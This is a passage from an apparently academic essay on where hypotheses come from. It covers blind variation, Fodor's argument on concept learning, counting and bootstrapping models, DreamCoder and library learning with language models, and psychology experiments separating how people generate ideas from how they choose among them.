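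Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry, by contrast, led him to think of some structures and not others, and he used the same knowledge to judge the ring once he had thought of it. Kronfeldner calls this *coupling*, because what selects the ideas also influences which ideas come up. She accepts that nobody knows exactly what happened in Kekulé's mind and that chance played a part, but a range of other evidence also supports coupling. For example, experts usually do better than novices on problems that call for creative solutions. She concludes that hypotheses are directed even though they are unjustified, so they aren't blind in the biologists' sense.

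The stronger claim could still hold if the blind guessing is unconscious. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that the mind unconsciously combines ideas in huge numbers and that only a few good combinations reach awareness. Direct evidence for such a process is hard to get, as Poincaré admitted. Kronfeldner cites experiments from 1995 in which Seifert and colleagues studied sudden insights that come after a break. Longer breaks did not make insight more likely, though one might expect them to if the mind kept combining ideas throughout. Insight became considerably more likely when people had got stuck on a problem and then came across a clue by chance during the break. They could use the clue because of what they already knew about the problem.

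### Degrees of guidance

Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, measures guidance on a scale instead of treating ideas as either blind or guided. He gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $p$, is the probability that the person produces the idea at the outset. The second, $u$, is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. The idea's *sightedness* $s$ and creativity $c$ are then

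$$s = puv, \qquad c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v).$$

| Idea | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $s$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fairly obvious hunch that works | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unusual hunch that mostly works | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| A useful discovery that nobody expected | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this version, an idea is blind to the extent that $v$ is close to 0. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) had defined blindness as the opposite of sightedness, which made some ideas count as blind even though people knew they would fail. For example, today's chemists would almost never explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that their predecessors thought burning things released. For that idea, $p$ and $u$ are close to 0 and $v$ is close to 1. Its sightedness is therefore close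 to 0, so the earlier definition made it almost perfectly blind, although any chemist knows that it would fail. The new definition does not count it as blind, because $v$ is close to 1.

Measuring $v$ is harder than defining it. When James Watson was trying to fit together the four bases in DNA, he had four possible arrangements and knew that one had to work. Simonton gives each arrangement a $v$ of about 0.25, its chance of success. But the phlogiston theory has a $v$ near 1 and almost no chance of success, so $v$ can't always equal the chance of success.

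The formula for creativity also contains the factor $1-v$, so a highly creative idea is blind by definition. Simonton acknowledges that this can look like a tautology, and offers predictions that could turn out false. Creative people should produce many ideas that fail, and their later ideas should not be steadily better than their earlier ones. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* fit both predictions, although Simonton says that single cases cannot confirm the theory. He would give it up as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas at the first try. Checking whether they do would be a good test of how much guidance they have, although even people who needed only one try might still have had to check that the idea worked.

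Kronfeldner objects to the idea of degrees of blindness. Guidance comes in degrees, she argues, but undirected variation is the complete absence of guidance by the selecting factors, so partly guided ideas are directed. If defenders reply that they only meant "unjustified", she says, they keep the comparison with evolution but lose most of what it was supposed to explain. Simonton's 2022 paper partly answers such criticism. He says he was wrong to equate blind variation with random variation, and he no longer calls the theory Darwinian. He still argues that people who go beyond their expertise can't avoid making mistakes, which is more plausible than the original claim and much less surprising.

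### How evolution improves its own variation

Biological evolution is the standard example of blind variation, yet it doesn't produce every kind of body with equal ease. An animal's development determines what a genetic mutation does to its body. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call their account of this *facilitated variation*. When a mutation lengthens the bones of a leg, for example, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust to the new shape as they grow, so the animal doesn't need a separate mutation for each of them.

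A simplified example with birds' beaks shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one gene controls the size of the upper half of the beak and another controls the lower half. Each gene mutates in one hatchling in 1,000, and the mutation is equally likely to make that half larger or smaller. A bird whose halves don't match can't crack seeds. A larger beak therefore works only if both halves grow larger in the same hatchling, which happens once in $2{,}000^2$, or four million, hatchlings. If a single gene controls both halves and mutates at the same rate, a larger working beak appears once in 2,000 hatchlings. In a population with 100,000 hatchlings a year, such a bird would hatch on average once every 40 years with two genes and 50 times a year with one.

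Past selection can favour the single control without foresight. The mutation that first links the two halves of the beak is as undirected as any other. If the seeds become harder for some years, then softer, then harder again, birds with linked halves more often have offspring whose beaks suit the new seeds, so the link spreads. Later generations inherit this way of developing, and more of their mutations produce usable beaks.

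Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that this process is a form of learning. Selection changes how strongly genes influence one another, much as training changes the connections in a neural network, and the result can carry over to conditions the population has never encountered. Much of the support comes from computer models, so it is less clear how often this happens in nature. The benefit also depends on new conditions resembling old ones. If a new food required a beak with a long upper half and a short lower half, the link between the two halves would hinder adaptation.

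Even with the link, mutations do not respond to what the birds currently need. Seeds may be getting harder on one island and softer on another, but mutations produce larger and smaller beaks equally often on both. Past selection has made matching beaks common without making the more useful size more likely, and each new bird is still untested.

Some defenders of blind variation say that hypotheses are guided in the same way, because a scientist's knowledge also comes from earlier trials. Kronfeldner replies that this explains where the knowledge came from but overlooks how the scientist uses it. An engineer designing a nutcracker for harder nuts will not propose a weaker one half the time. I think the relevant difference is that people can adjust their proposals to the problem in front of them, while mutation can't.

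Both sides can still accept much of the same account. Kronfeldner agrees that nobody knows in advance whether a new hypothesis is worthwhile, and Campbell agreed that knowledge narrows the range of trials. Guidance comes from earlier selection, whether in a person's own work, in the history of a science or in the evolution of the brain, and the rest is trial. How much is left to trial varies widely. James Watson's knowledge of chemistry had left only four possible arrangements, so he could fail at most three times. He could have narrowed them further by using Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of certain pairs of bases, but he did not use it.

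## Whether a system can enlarge its own hypothesis space

Anyone who makes a guess, blind or guided, has to build it from ideas they already have. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded from this that nobody can learn a really new concept. If he was right, a learner can only choose among hypotheses it could express from the start.

### Fodor's circle

Suppose a child has sorted objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. Then she plays with paper clips, which stick to magnets but not to one another. To make sense of them she needs a further category, "magnetic". Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out Fodor's argument that she cannot learn it. Applied to this child, it runs roughly as follows:

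1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis that involves it and confirming that hypothesis by experience.
2. To consider a hypothesis about magnetic things, the child must be able to think of things as magnetic.
3. Anyone who can think of things as magnetic already has the concept "magnetic".
4. So the child must have the concept before she can test the hypothesis.
5. Nobody can learn a concept that they already have.
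6. So the child can't learn "magnetic", and the same reasoning applies to every other concept.

Fodor argued in 1975 that most concepts must be innate. He later allowed that people may acquire many of them after birth, but only by some process that doesn't count as learning.

One reply is that "having" a concept can mean either being able to assemble it from other concepts or having already assembled it. Someone who has the concepts "not", "married" and "man" has "unmarried man" in the first sense, even if the combination has never crossed their mind. If learning a concept means assembling it, people learn new concepts all the time.

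This is a good account of "unmarried man", but it doesn't refute Fodor's main point. The assembled concept was already in the hypothesis space, and the account doesn't explain where the parts came from. Computer models of concept learning have the same limitation. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* gives the example of a program that invents new handwritten characters by combining simple strokes that its designers built in.

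The stock of parts could be small, since a programming language needs only a handful of instructions to express every computation. But it is not obvious that any combination of them amounts to the concept of pain or of red. Fodor thought in 1975 that most concepts have no parts.

### Learning to count

Many of Fodor's critics reject step 1, because they think people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses. One of them, the psychologist Susan Carey, uses children learning to count as her main example. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines her account. A child begins by reciting "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". At about 30 months, she hands over one fish when asked for "one fish", but several when asked for any other number. She gradually attaches the next few words to groups small enough to take in at a glance. Then she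 realises that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before, and she can use the entire list.

Carey calls this kind of learning *bootstrapping* and thinks it gives children a more powerful set of concepts than they had before. *How to grow a self* treats bootstrapping as a way for a Bayesian learner to expand its hypothesis space.

Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the child's evidence does not single out the natural numbers. Everything she has seen so far would also fit a list of number words that went round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that "one" came after "twelve" and also named groups of thirteen. Moving to the next word would still mean adding one thing. To rule out the circle, she would have to know that the list never returns to its beginning, and so would already understand much of what bootstrapping was supposed to teach her.

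Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, offer an answer in the form of a computer model. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a group of objects and return a number word. With little data, the model settles on programs that handle only the smallest groups. With more data, it jumps to a rule that works for a group of any size:

- If the group has one member, answer "one".
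- Otherwise, remove one member, apply this same rule to the rest, and answer with the next word in the list.

For three fish, the rule removes two of them one at a time, labels the remaining fish "one", and moves forward two words to "three". A circular rule is also in the hypothesis space, but it needs extra instructions for going back to the start, and the model gives shorter programs higher prior probability. If a circular rule needed three more instructions, each drawn from 20 equally likely options, its prior probability would be 8,000 times lower. So the child only has to prefer simple rules and doesn't have to know that the list never loops.

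That is a reasonable answer to Rips, although which rule is simpler depends on the language. A child born with instructions for clock arithmetic might prefer the circular rule. Because the choice of instructions matters, Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023), in *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, reran the model with different built-in sets.

The model is much less useful as a reply to Fodor. Its designers gave it every operation in the counting rule, including the ability to apply a rule within itself, so it could express the rule before it saw any data. The model does explain how a child's understanding can change suddenly while her hypothesis space stays the same. Carey's evidence of a leap in understanding therefore does not by itself show that children gain the power to express something new.

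### Thinking of something by luck

Deigan accepts that learning a concept means testing hypotheses, but disputes step 2, which assumes that anyone who does something had the ability to do it. A terrible golfer can hit a hole-in-one thanks to a lucky bounce. A student can draw ball 58 from a bag of 10,000 balls without having the ability to pick out that ball. Similarly, a child might once think of things as magnetic by luck, before she has the ability to do so.

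The luck comes from random sampling, which many cognitive scientists believe the mind uses to test hypotheses. In a 2012 model by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, a learner starts with a random theory and replaces a randomly chosen part of it. The learner keeps the new theory if it fits the observations better, and may keep it even if it fits worse, with a probability that depends on how much worse. The replacement can include a new label that gets its meaning only from the laws that mention it. So the child might happen on a theory with a third kind of object, one that is attracted to magnets but not to others of its kind. The theory fits the paper clips, so she keeps it and builds on it. On Deigan's account, she doesn't have the concept until she has done this.

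One objection is that the child can't draw a hypothesis at random unless it is already in her head, just as ball 58 can't be drawn unless it is already in the bag. Deigan replies that the learner constructs each hypothesis when she needs it. This seems right, since people can say sentences they have never stored. Another objection is that testing a hypothesis takes skill, so the child must be able to think about it by the time she tests it. Deigan compares her to a bad golfer whose ball lands by luck a foot from the hole. He can make the easy putt, but he still doesn't have the ability to play the hole that well.

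The argument works best for very unlikely thoughts, which is a problem because nearly all children learn many of the same concepts. Suppose the chance of hitting on "magnetic" is 1 in 10,000 per attempt. A child who makes 50,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of learning the concept, and it seems odd to say that she lacked the ability to do something she was almost certain to do. Deigan could answer that she lacked it on any given occasion. Whether she had the ability then depends on how much time we give her, so the question is about her reachable set.

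The child's hypothesis space did not grow, because her way of constructing theories could always have produced this theory. Ullman and colleagues concede this to Fodor, writing that in one sense learning is only "transporting probability mass from one part of the hypothesis space onto another". Deigan thinks they concede too much, and he is right if the question is what the child can reliably think of.

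### Naming a useful part

A learner can greatly change what it can find without changing what it can express. Suppose a programming language has 20 basic instructions, or *primitives*, and the solution to a task is a program of 12 steps. There are $20^{12}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$, programs of that length, and a computer that tested a million a second would need 130 years to test them all.

Suppose that eight of those steps form a part that is useful on its own, and the learner names this part as a new function. The solution then takes five steps, one of which is the new function. The language now has 21 instructions, so the solution is one of $21^5$, or about 4 million, programs, and the computer can test them all in four seconds. The hypothesis space is unchanged, because anyone could replace the function with the eight instructions it stands for, but the solution is now in the reachable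 set.

The learner still has to find the eight-step part. If an easier task needs only those steps, the computer can test every program of that length in about seven hours. Solving the easier task first and then the hard one therefore takes less than a day, while solving the hard one alone could take a century.

Named functions also enlarge the search, because each one adds an option at every step. If a language had 100 named functions and only one helped with this task, there would be about 25 billion five-step programs, and testing them would take seven hours instead of four seconds.

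People also seem to reuse named parts. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023), people saw a "magic egg" change the number of segments in a stick by touching it. The rule was to multiply the number of segments by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots. Everyone saw the same six examples, but one group saw the three simple ones, which involved only stripes, first and the other saw them last. In the first group, 37.8% worked out the full rule, against 6% in the second. Both groups surely knew how to multiply and subtract, so the order of the examples affected how likely they were to find the rule, not whether they could express it.

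Among those who concluded from the simple examples that one feature multiplies, 79% later found the full rule. Of the people who started with the harder examples, 89% wrote complicated first guesses, and half of these people kept or elaborated their guesses after seeing the simple examples. People can apparently reuse a poor first idea as part of later ones, just as they can a good one.

Zhao and colleagues also gave some people examples that fitted two rules equally well: multiply and then subtract, or subtract and then multiply. Among those who started with the multiplication examples, 24.5% chose to multiply first and only one person chose to subtract first. In later experiments, swapping the two halves of the lesson cut the share who multiplied first from 25.4% to 8.7%.

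### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2020, finds and names such parts for itself. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle with three phases:

1. *Solve.* The system searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, trying the most promising first, and keeps up to five solutions for each task.
2. *Compress.* It looks for parts that the solutions share, and adds a part to its library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
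3. *Train.* It writes random programs with the functions in its library and uses them to make up practice problems. It then trains a neural network on these problems and on the real ones, so that the network can predict from a task's examples which functions the solution will need.

Then the cycle starts again with a larger library and a better generator.

The compression phase favours parts that recur. If an eight-step part appears in six solutions, writing it out each time takes 48 steps, while defining it once and calling it six times takes 14. A part that appears in a single solution isn't worth naming, because the definition and the call together take nine steps instead of eight. Shared parts can be hard to detect. A program that doubles every number in a list may look different from one that subtracts one from every number, so DreamCoder rewrites them in many equivalent ways, about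 $10^{14}$ in this case, and stores the results in a compact form. It finds that both programs apply some operation to each item, and adds that pattern to its library.

The search has to cover roughly $b^d$ programs, where $d$ is the length of the program and $b$ is the number of likely options at each step. A library reduces $d but raises $b$, and the neural network lowers $b$ again. In the example with 21 instructions, a network that narrowed the choice to five at each step would leave 3,125 five-step programs instead of 4 million.

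DreamCoder learned to sort lists by first learning simpler functions, which pick out the items that pass a test, then find the largest number, and then find the $n$th largest. With these, it found a sorting program of five function calls in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years. On 108 text-editing problems, the system's success rate within ten minutes rose from 3.7% to 79.6%. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, after working out operations on vectors and a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of distance.

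On picture-drawing and tower-building tasks, the full system solved nearly all the new problems, while versions lacking either the library or the network solved at most 60%. People still supplied a lot, including the training tasks and, for the physics, numerical data that already obeyed each law. Ellis and colleagues say that DreamCoder could in principle have written equivalent programs in its starting language.

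### Libraries built with language models

Language models write code and proofs well, so researchers have also used them to build libraries, with disappointing early results. LEGO-Prover, for example, stores *lemmas*, small results that later proofs can use. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs that LEGO-Prover produced using GPT-4o mini and found no stored lemma that appeared word for word in more than one proof. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) had already described such libraries as "single-use".

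When both methods used a stronger model, GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover still seemed to beat a simpler method with no library, solving 29.3% of problems against 23.1%. But each of its attempts used about six times as much computation. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave both methods the same amount, LEGO-Prover's score fell to 23.8%, so almost all of the library's apparent benefit came from the extra computation.

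A newer system, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has much better evidence of reuse and follows DreamCoder's cycle more closely. Xujie Si worked on both this paper and the critical one. *DreamProver* tries to prove a set of training theorems and breaks the hard ones into smaller results. It then groups similar results, prompts a language model for a more general lemma to cover each group, and keeps only the lemmas it can prove. It also deletes lemmas it seldom uses, which keeps the library below 100 lemmas.

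Across three areas of mathematics, DreamProver used an average of 58% of its lemmas in proofs of new theorems. It proved 104 of 154 inequalities, compared with 55 without a library. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repeated cycles, the total fell to 76. When they also stopped grouping similar results, it fell to 53, slightly fewer than with no library. They attribute the second drop to the library growing so large that useful lemmas were hard to find.

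The most striking gains were in plane geometry, where the standard lemma library offers little help. On 29 competition problems, three language models working alone solved zero to three, while the same models in DreamProver solved 14 to 16. DreamProver's library may not account for all of the improvement, because the system also breaks hard problems into parts.

A lemma works like a named function. A mathematician could replace each use of it with its full proof, so DreamProver changes which proofs a model can find but not which theorems have proofs. Its lemmas help only if future theorems resemble past ones. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines this problem by comparing how people and systems based on language models build a library without knowing which tasks will come next.

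### Claims of more radical novelty

Some writers think that the most creative ideas do more than rearrange existing parts. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules.
- *Transformational* creativity changes the style or the rules themselves.

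Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, quotes Boden as saying that people transform a conceptual space by "altering, adding, or deleting dimensions" of it. A composer who stops using keys altogether transforms the space of music in this way, whereas writing an unusual fugue only explores it.

Ord gives a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose a surveyor has measured the height of the ground at three points on a map, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). Estimating the height at (1.5,1.5) is interpolation, because that point lies between measured points. Estimating it at (5,5), further along the same line, is extrapolation. Estimating it at (1,2), which is off the line, is what Ord calls *hyperpolation*.

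Data collected along a line can sometimes suggest values at points off that line. Suppose the heights along the line $y=1$ follow the curve $\sqrt{x^2+1}$. The simplest surface that contains this curve is the cone $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. The cone gives a height of 5 at the point (3,4), whereas extending the curve unchanged in the $y$ direction would give about 3.2. Ord argues that the cone is the better guess because it is simpler than the curve. People do something similar when they see a curved patch of lamplight on a wall and picture the whole cone of light.

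Hyperpolation goes beyond the data but stays within the hypothesis space. Ord describes it as Bayesian inference from a prior over possible surfaces, so a learner can infer the cone only if it is among those surfaces. A learner whose hypotheses described only heights along the line could not hyperpolate.

The common claim that neural networks "only interpolate" involves the same confusion between data and hypotheses. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) points out that in high dimensions a new example almost never lies between the old ones, unless there are enormously many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, and every pixel has an independent random brightness. A new image can lie between the old ones only if each of its pixels is within the range of brightness that pixel had in the old images. The chance of this is $(999/1001)^{10{,}000}$,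 or about two in a billion. So a network that handles new images well is nearly always doing more than interpolation in the strict sense.

Ord's strict definition of hyperpolation has the opposite problem. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, 10,001 typical data points span every direction, so hyperpolation is impossible. He therefore suggests applying the idea to curved surfaces that real data lie close to.

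Heninger's *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024) is about cases where nobody knows beforehand what the new dimension should be. He defines the *span* of a set of ideas as everything people could make by recombining those ideas or their parts. He claims that people can go beyond this span and that neural networks can't, because each layer only combines what it receives from the layer before. For example, he would be surprised if a model trained only to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry by 2050.

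Heninger's best evidence about people is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children in 1977, and by 1983 it had 400 pupils, who had arrived with a few hundred signs each at most. By 1986, they had invented a language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in that time by searching through possible gestures. That does count against a blind search. But, much as Fodor would have said, children born with a strong tendency towards certain kinds of grammar would have had far less to search, and those grammars would already have been in their hypothesis space.

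Another problem with the argument about networks is that it applies equally to brains. A brain's output, like a network's, depends on its structure, past experience, current input and chance. Heninger points out that real neurons are more complicated and can amplify tiny random differences. That would make a brain harder to predict, but it doesn't explain how a brain would get beyond recombination, and he admits that he doesn't know how it does.

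Whether something counts as a recombination depends on how small the parts are. Heninger concedes this for chess, where a program can search sequences of ordinary moves and find a strategy that no combination of known strategies would produce. Every book in English is a recombination of letters. In Ord's account of evolution, the first wing was unlike any earlier limb, but the DNA for it used the same four letters as all other DNA.

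### When the language is already universal

A *universal* language, such as DreamCoder's starting language, can express every computation, so adding new functions cannot extend what it can express. A system with a universal language therefore never leaves its hypothesis space, however original its ideas are. The same is true of Einstein, if human thought is a kind of computation. Asking whether a thinker has left its hypothesis space thus doesn't help distinguish great ideas from ordinary ones.

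Some systems use narrower languages, which can grow. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes how to construct a specialised language in which each of a set of tasks has a solution. A system that did this for itself would gain hypotheses that its old language could not express. But the range of languages it could construct would still be fixed, much like the family of spaces in Baxter's model, so the system as a whole would not have gained any hypotheses.

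Universality also assumes unlimited memory, which no real learner has. Suppose a person can hold only eight steps in mind at once. She can't think through a 12-step program unless a named function shortens it to five steps. The new name lets her have a thought she couldn't have before, and a pencil and paper might do the same. This is probably the clearest sense in which people enlarge their own hypothesis spaces.

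In other cases, it is more useful to ask how much easier an idea has become to find. Naming the eight-step part made the 12-step solution about a billion times easier to find, whether or not the solution counts as new.

Heninger's example of hyperbolic geometry shows how little being able to express an idea may matter. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a line through a given point outside it, and hyperbolic geometry allows more than one. Anyone who could state the first rule could state the second. In 1733 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri worked out many consequences of the second rule while trying to prove it impossible. He found no real contradiction, but rejected the rule because he thought the results were contrary to the nature of straight lines. He had produced the right candidate, but about a century passed before other mathematicians published it as a geometry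 in its own right.

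## Evidence from people on generating and choosing

Saccheri thought of the right geometry and then rejected it, so his mistake was in evaluation. Most failures are harder to classify, because an observer sees only the final answer. Psychologists have therefore looked for influences that change which ideas occur to people without changing how people judge them, or the reverse.

### What comes to mind and what people pick

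Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They distinguish two ways of valuing an action. A *cached value* is a stored average of how well the action has turned out before, such as "steak is good", and is quick to look up. A *context-specific value* takes some thought and accounts for the present situation, such as a dinner guest being vegetarian. Morris and colleagues propose that people use cached values to bring a few options to mind, then use context-specific values to choose among them.

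The two values usually agree, so the experiments used situations where they don't. In the first study, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner to cook. Then they listed every dish they had thought of, including those they had rejected immediately. They rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the restrictions, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07).

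Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% below. The dishes people chose were much more suitable, with 85% above the midpoint and 3% below. People seem to have thought mainly of food they liked and then picked something suitable.

They may instead have thought of food they ate often. In another study, 105 people also rated how often they ate each dish. General liking was still the best predictor of what came to mind, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, against 0.12 for frequency. But people gave all these ratings after choosing, and they may know more dishes they like than they dislike.

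Three further studies, with 1,023 people in total, avoided both problems by creating the cached values in the laboratory. Over 132 choices between pairs of months, each person learned that every month was worth a different number of points, from 1 to 12, assigned at random. The experimenters then asked people to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and explained that the points were irrelevant. Months worth more points still came to mind more often in all three studies. Once a month had come to mind, its third letter had a large effect on whether the person chose it, but its points had no detectable effect.

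Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the dinners, but the effect is small. In the first study, the estimated odds of coming to mind were about 40% higher for a month worth 12 points than for a month worth 1. In the second, where the team registered its prediction in advance, they were about 25% higher. People also reported their thoughts from memory, and may have been more likely to remember considering a valuable month.

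When 1,787 people did the task with either gains or losses, value had a clear effect for gains but none for losses. Good options can also come to mind when they aren't useful. Morris and colleagues asked 387 people to name either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. People asked for the worst dinner thought of dishes they liked over six times as often as people asked for the best dinner thought of dishes they disliked.

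Relying on cached values is inefficient in these experiments, which Morris and colleagues designed to make past value misleading. It usually works well when past value is a reasonable guide. They simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, where evaluating an action took one unit and carrying it out took 25. Suppose the correlation between cached and context-specific values is 0.5, and rewards are in standard deviations above the average action:

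| Actions evaluated before each choice | Actions carried out | Average reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest cached value wins) | 41 | 1.6 | 66 |
| The five with the highest cached values | 34 | 2.4 | 83 |
| All 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In the main simulations, considering between 2 and 12 actions gave the highest total unless the two values were perfectly correlated. AlphaZero similarly divides the work between a policy learned from earlier games and a search that examines the current position.

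### Thinking of a rule and judging it

Everyone in the months study already knew all twelve months. Finding an unknown rule is harder, because the person has to construct the candidates.

In *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010) had 40 students read a story about teachers trying to predict which child would win a playground game. In one version the teachers succeeded by arranging the children by height, and in the other by shirt colour. The students then received some blue blocks and evidence about which blocks made others light up. The hidden rule was that the blocks were ranked by strength, and stronger blocks lit weaker ones. Thirteen of the 20 students who read about height found the rule, compared with seven of the other 20. All the students then rated four rules the experimenters supplied, and the two groups gave the correct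 rule similar ratings, 5.3 and 5.6 out of 7.

One would expect this pattern if the story affected generation but not evaluation. However, the difference between 13 and 7 just misses the usual standard for statistical significance ($p = 0.058$). With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a rise in the ratings of up to about a point.

Brockbank and Walker (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*. In their first experiment, 86 students saw eight fishing lures, each made of one shape above another, and learned which ones caught fish. A lure worked if its bottom shape was pointy. After seeing each result, half the students explained it and the other half described the lure. Twenty-two of the 43 explainers then stated a correct rule, compared with eight of the 43 describers.

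The explainers didn't remember the lures any better, and they mentioned fewer of the lures' features, about 1.1 per lure against 3.8. But they used general terms such as "pointy" more often, about 0.5 times per lure against 0.1. Explaining seems to have changed the kind of ideas they had. The rule also suited explainers, because asking why a lure catches fish may lead people to think of sharp hooks. Brockbank and Walker chose it partly for that reason, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining would help people find an arbitrary rule.

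The effect on evaluation was less clear at first. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* (Brockbank and Walker, 2020), which first reported this experiment, described explaining as having "less effect" on evaluation, rather than none. Explainers rated the correct rule 6.6 out of 7 and describers rated it 6.1, a difference that was just significant. Some of this difference may have been a side effect of generation, since more of the explainers had found the rule, and people who have found a rule tend to rate it highly. Among students who had not found it, explainers rated it 6.2 and describers 5.9, which is not a significant difference.

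In a second experiment, 164 students only rated supplied rules, on a scale from 1 to 100, and did not have to state one themselves. Explainers gave the correct rule an average of 81 and describers gave it 85. With this many students, explaining is unlikely to raise the rating by more than about four points. The experiment did not retest generation, so the evidence here that explaining helps people produce the rule comes only from the 86 students in the first experiment.

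If generation and evaluation respond to different things, researchers who study only people's final answers can misread them. Bonawitz and Griffiths imagine a person who thinks of each hypothesis $h$ with probability $q(h)$ and applies Bayes' rule only to the hypotheses she has thought of. With enough samples, her conclusions resemble those of an ideal reasoner whose beliefs are proportional to

$$P(d \mid h)\,P(h)\,q(h).$$

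Suppose two rules fit the data equally well and people find them equally plausible, but one comes to mind nine times as often. People will answer with that rule nine times as often, and a researcher who ignores $q$ will conclude that they find it nine times as plausible. A prior estimated from behaviour therefore mixes how plausible people find a hypothesis with how easily they think of it.

### Supplying the hypotheses

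Another way to separate generating from choosing is to give people the hypotheses. *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks* (1997) reports an experiment with 108 undergraduates on three rule-discovery tasks. Before testing, students generated their own hypotheses, received them from other students or the experimenter, or did neither. Those given the experimenter's hypotheses did significantly better than all the others. Generating hypotheses beforehand did not in itself improve performance.

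Among the students who made their own lists, those who included the correct rule were more likely to solve the problem. This suggests that the others did worse because their lists lacked the correct rule. But the students who listed it may also have been better at testing rules, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Outside a laboratory, nobody gives people a list of possible answers, so something else has to narrow the possibilities. The cognitive scientist Laura Schulz has proposed that the form of a problem helps narrow them. Someone who asks "where?" already knows that the answer is a place, and someone who asks "when?" knows that it is a time. The case of the fishing lures fits this proposal, because "Why did it catch a fish?" calls for a cause and a request for a description does not.

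However, knowing what form the answer must take is not always enough. People in the months study knew what they needed, but few people can search their memory for words by third letter. Irrelevant points influenced what they thought of. Dinners are easier to search for because someone who needs soft food can think of soft dishes directly. That may be why suitability had some effect on which dinners came to mind.

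### Two searches in science

A scientist has to think of experiments as well as hypotheses. Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, described discovery as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Scientists use their current hypothesis to help choose an experiment, and the result may lead them to a new hypothesis or show that the current one is wrong.

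In one study, adults learned to program a toy vehicle called BigTrak and then tried to find out what its "repeat" key did. "Repeat 4" made the vehicle repeat its last four steps once, but people often supposed it would repeat the whole program, or the last step, four times. To discover the key's function, they needed a different kind of hypothesis, in which the number sets how many steps are repeated rather than how many times.

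Klahr and Dunbar used the name "theorists" for participants who found the right kind of hypothesis by searching their memories. The "experimenters" gave up on their first ideas and tried programs without a definite hypothesis until the results suggested one. Someone who is short of ideas can therefore get them by searching the space of experiments.

This account complicates the division between generating and evaluating, because a test is part of evaluation but somebody has to think of it. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, for example, a student may fail to think of a triple that would refute her rule. If generating is a separate capacity, people could be using it in both spaces, and poor evaluation may sometimes be a failure to generate tests.

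### A model that samples and stops early

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, begin with a contrast in earlier research. When experimenters supply all the hypotheses, people's judgements can come close to what Bayes' rule recommends. When people have to produce the hypotheses themselves, they make systematic errors. The contrast is not entirely fair, because the good performances come mostly from familiar kinds of judgement, such as predicting how long everyday events will last. (The Schulz here is Eric Schulz.)

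To explain the errors, Dasgupta and colleagues use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a standard method for approximating probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. In their version, a person who wants to explain some data $d$ does the following:

1. Start with a hypothesis $h$, either one that the question mentions or one that comes to mind.
2. Think of another hypothesis, $h'$.
3. Move to $h'$ with probability
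$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}\right),$$
and otherwise stay with $h$.
4. Repeat, and take the share of steps spent on each hypothesis as its probability.

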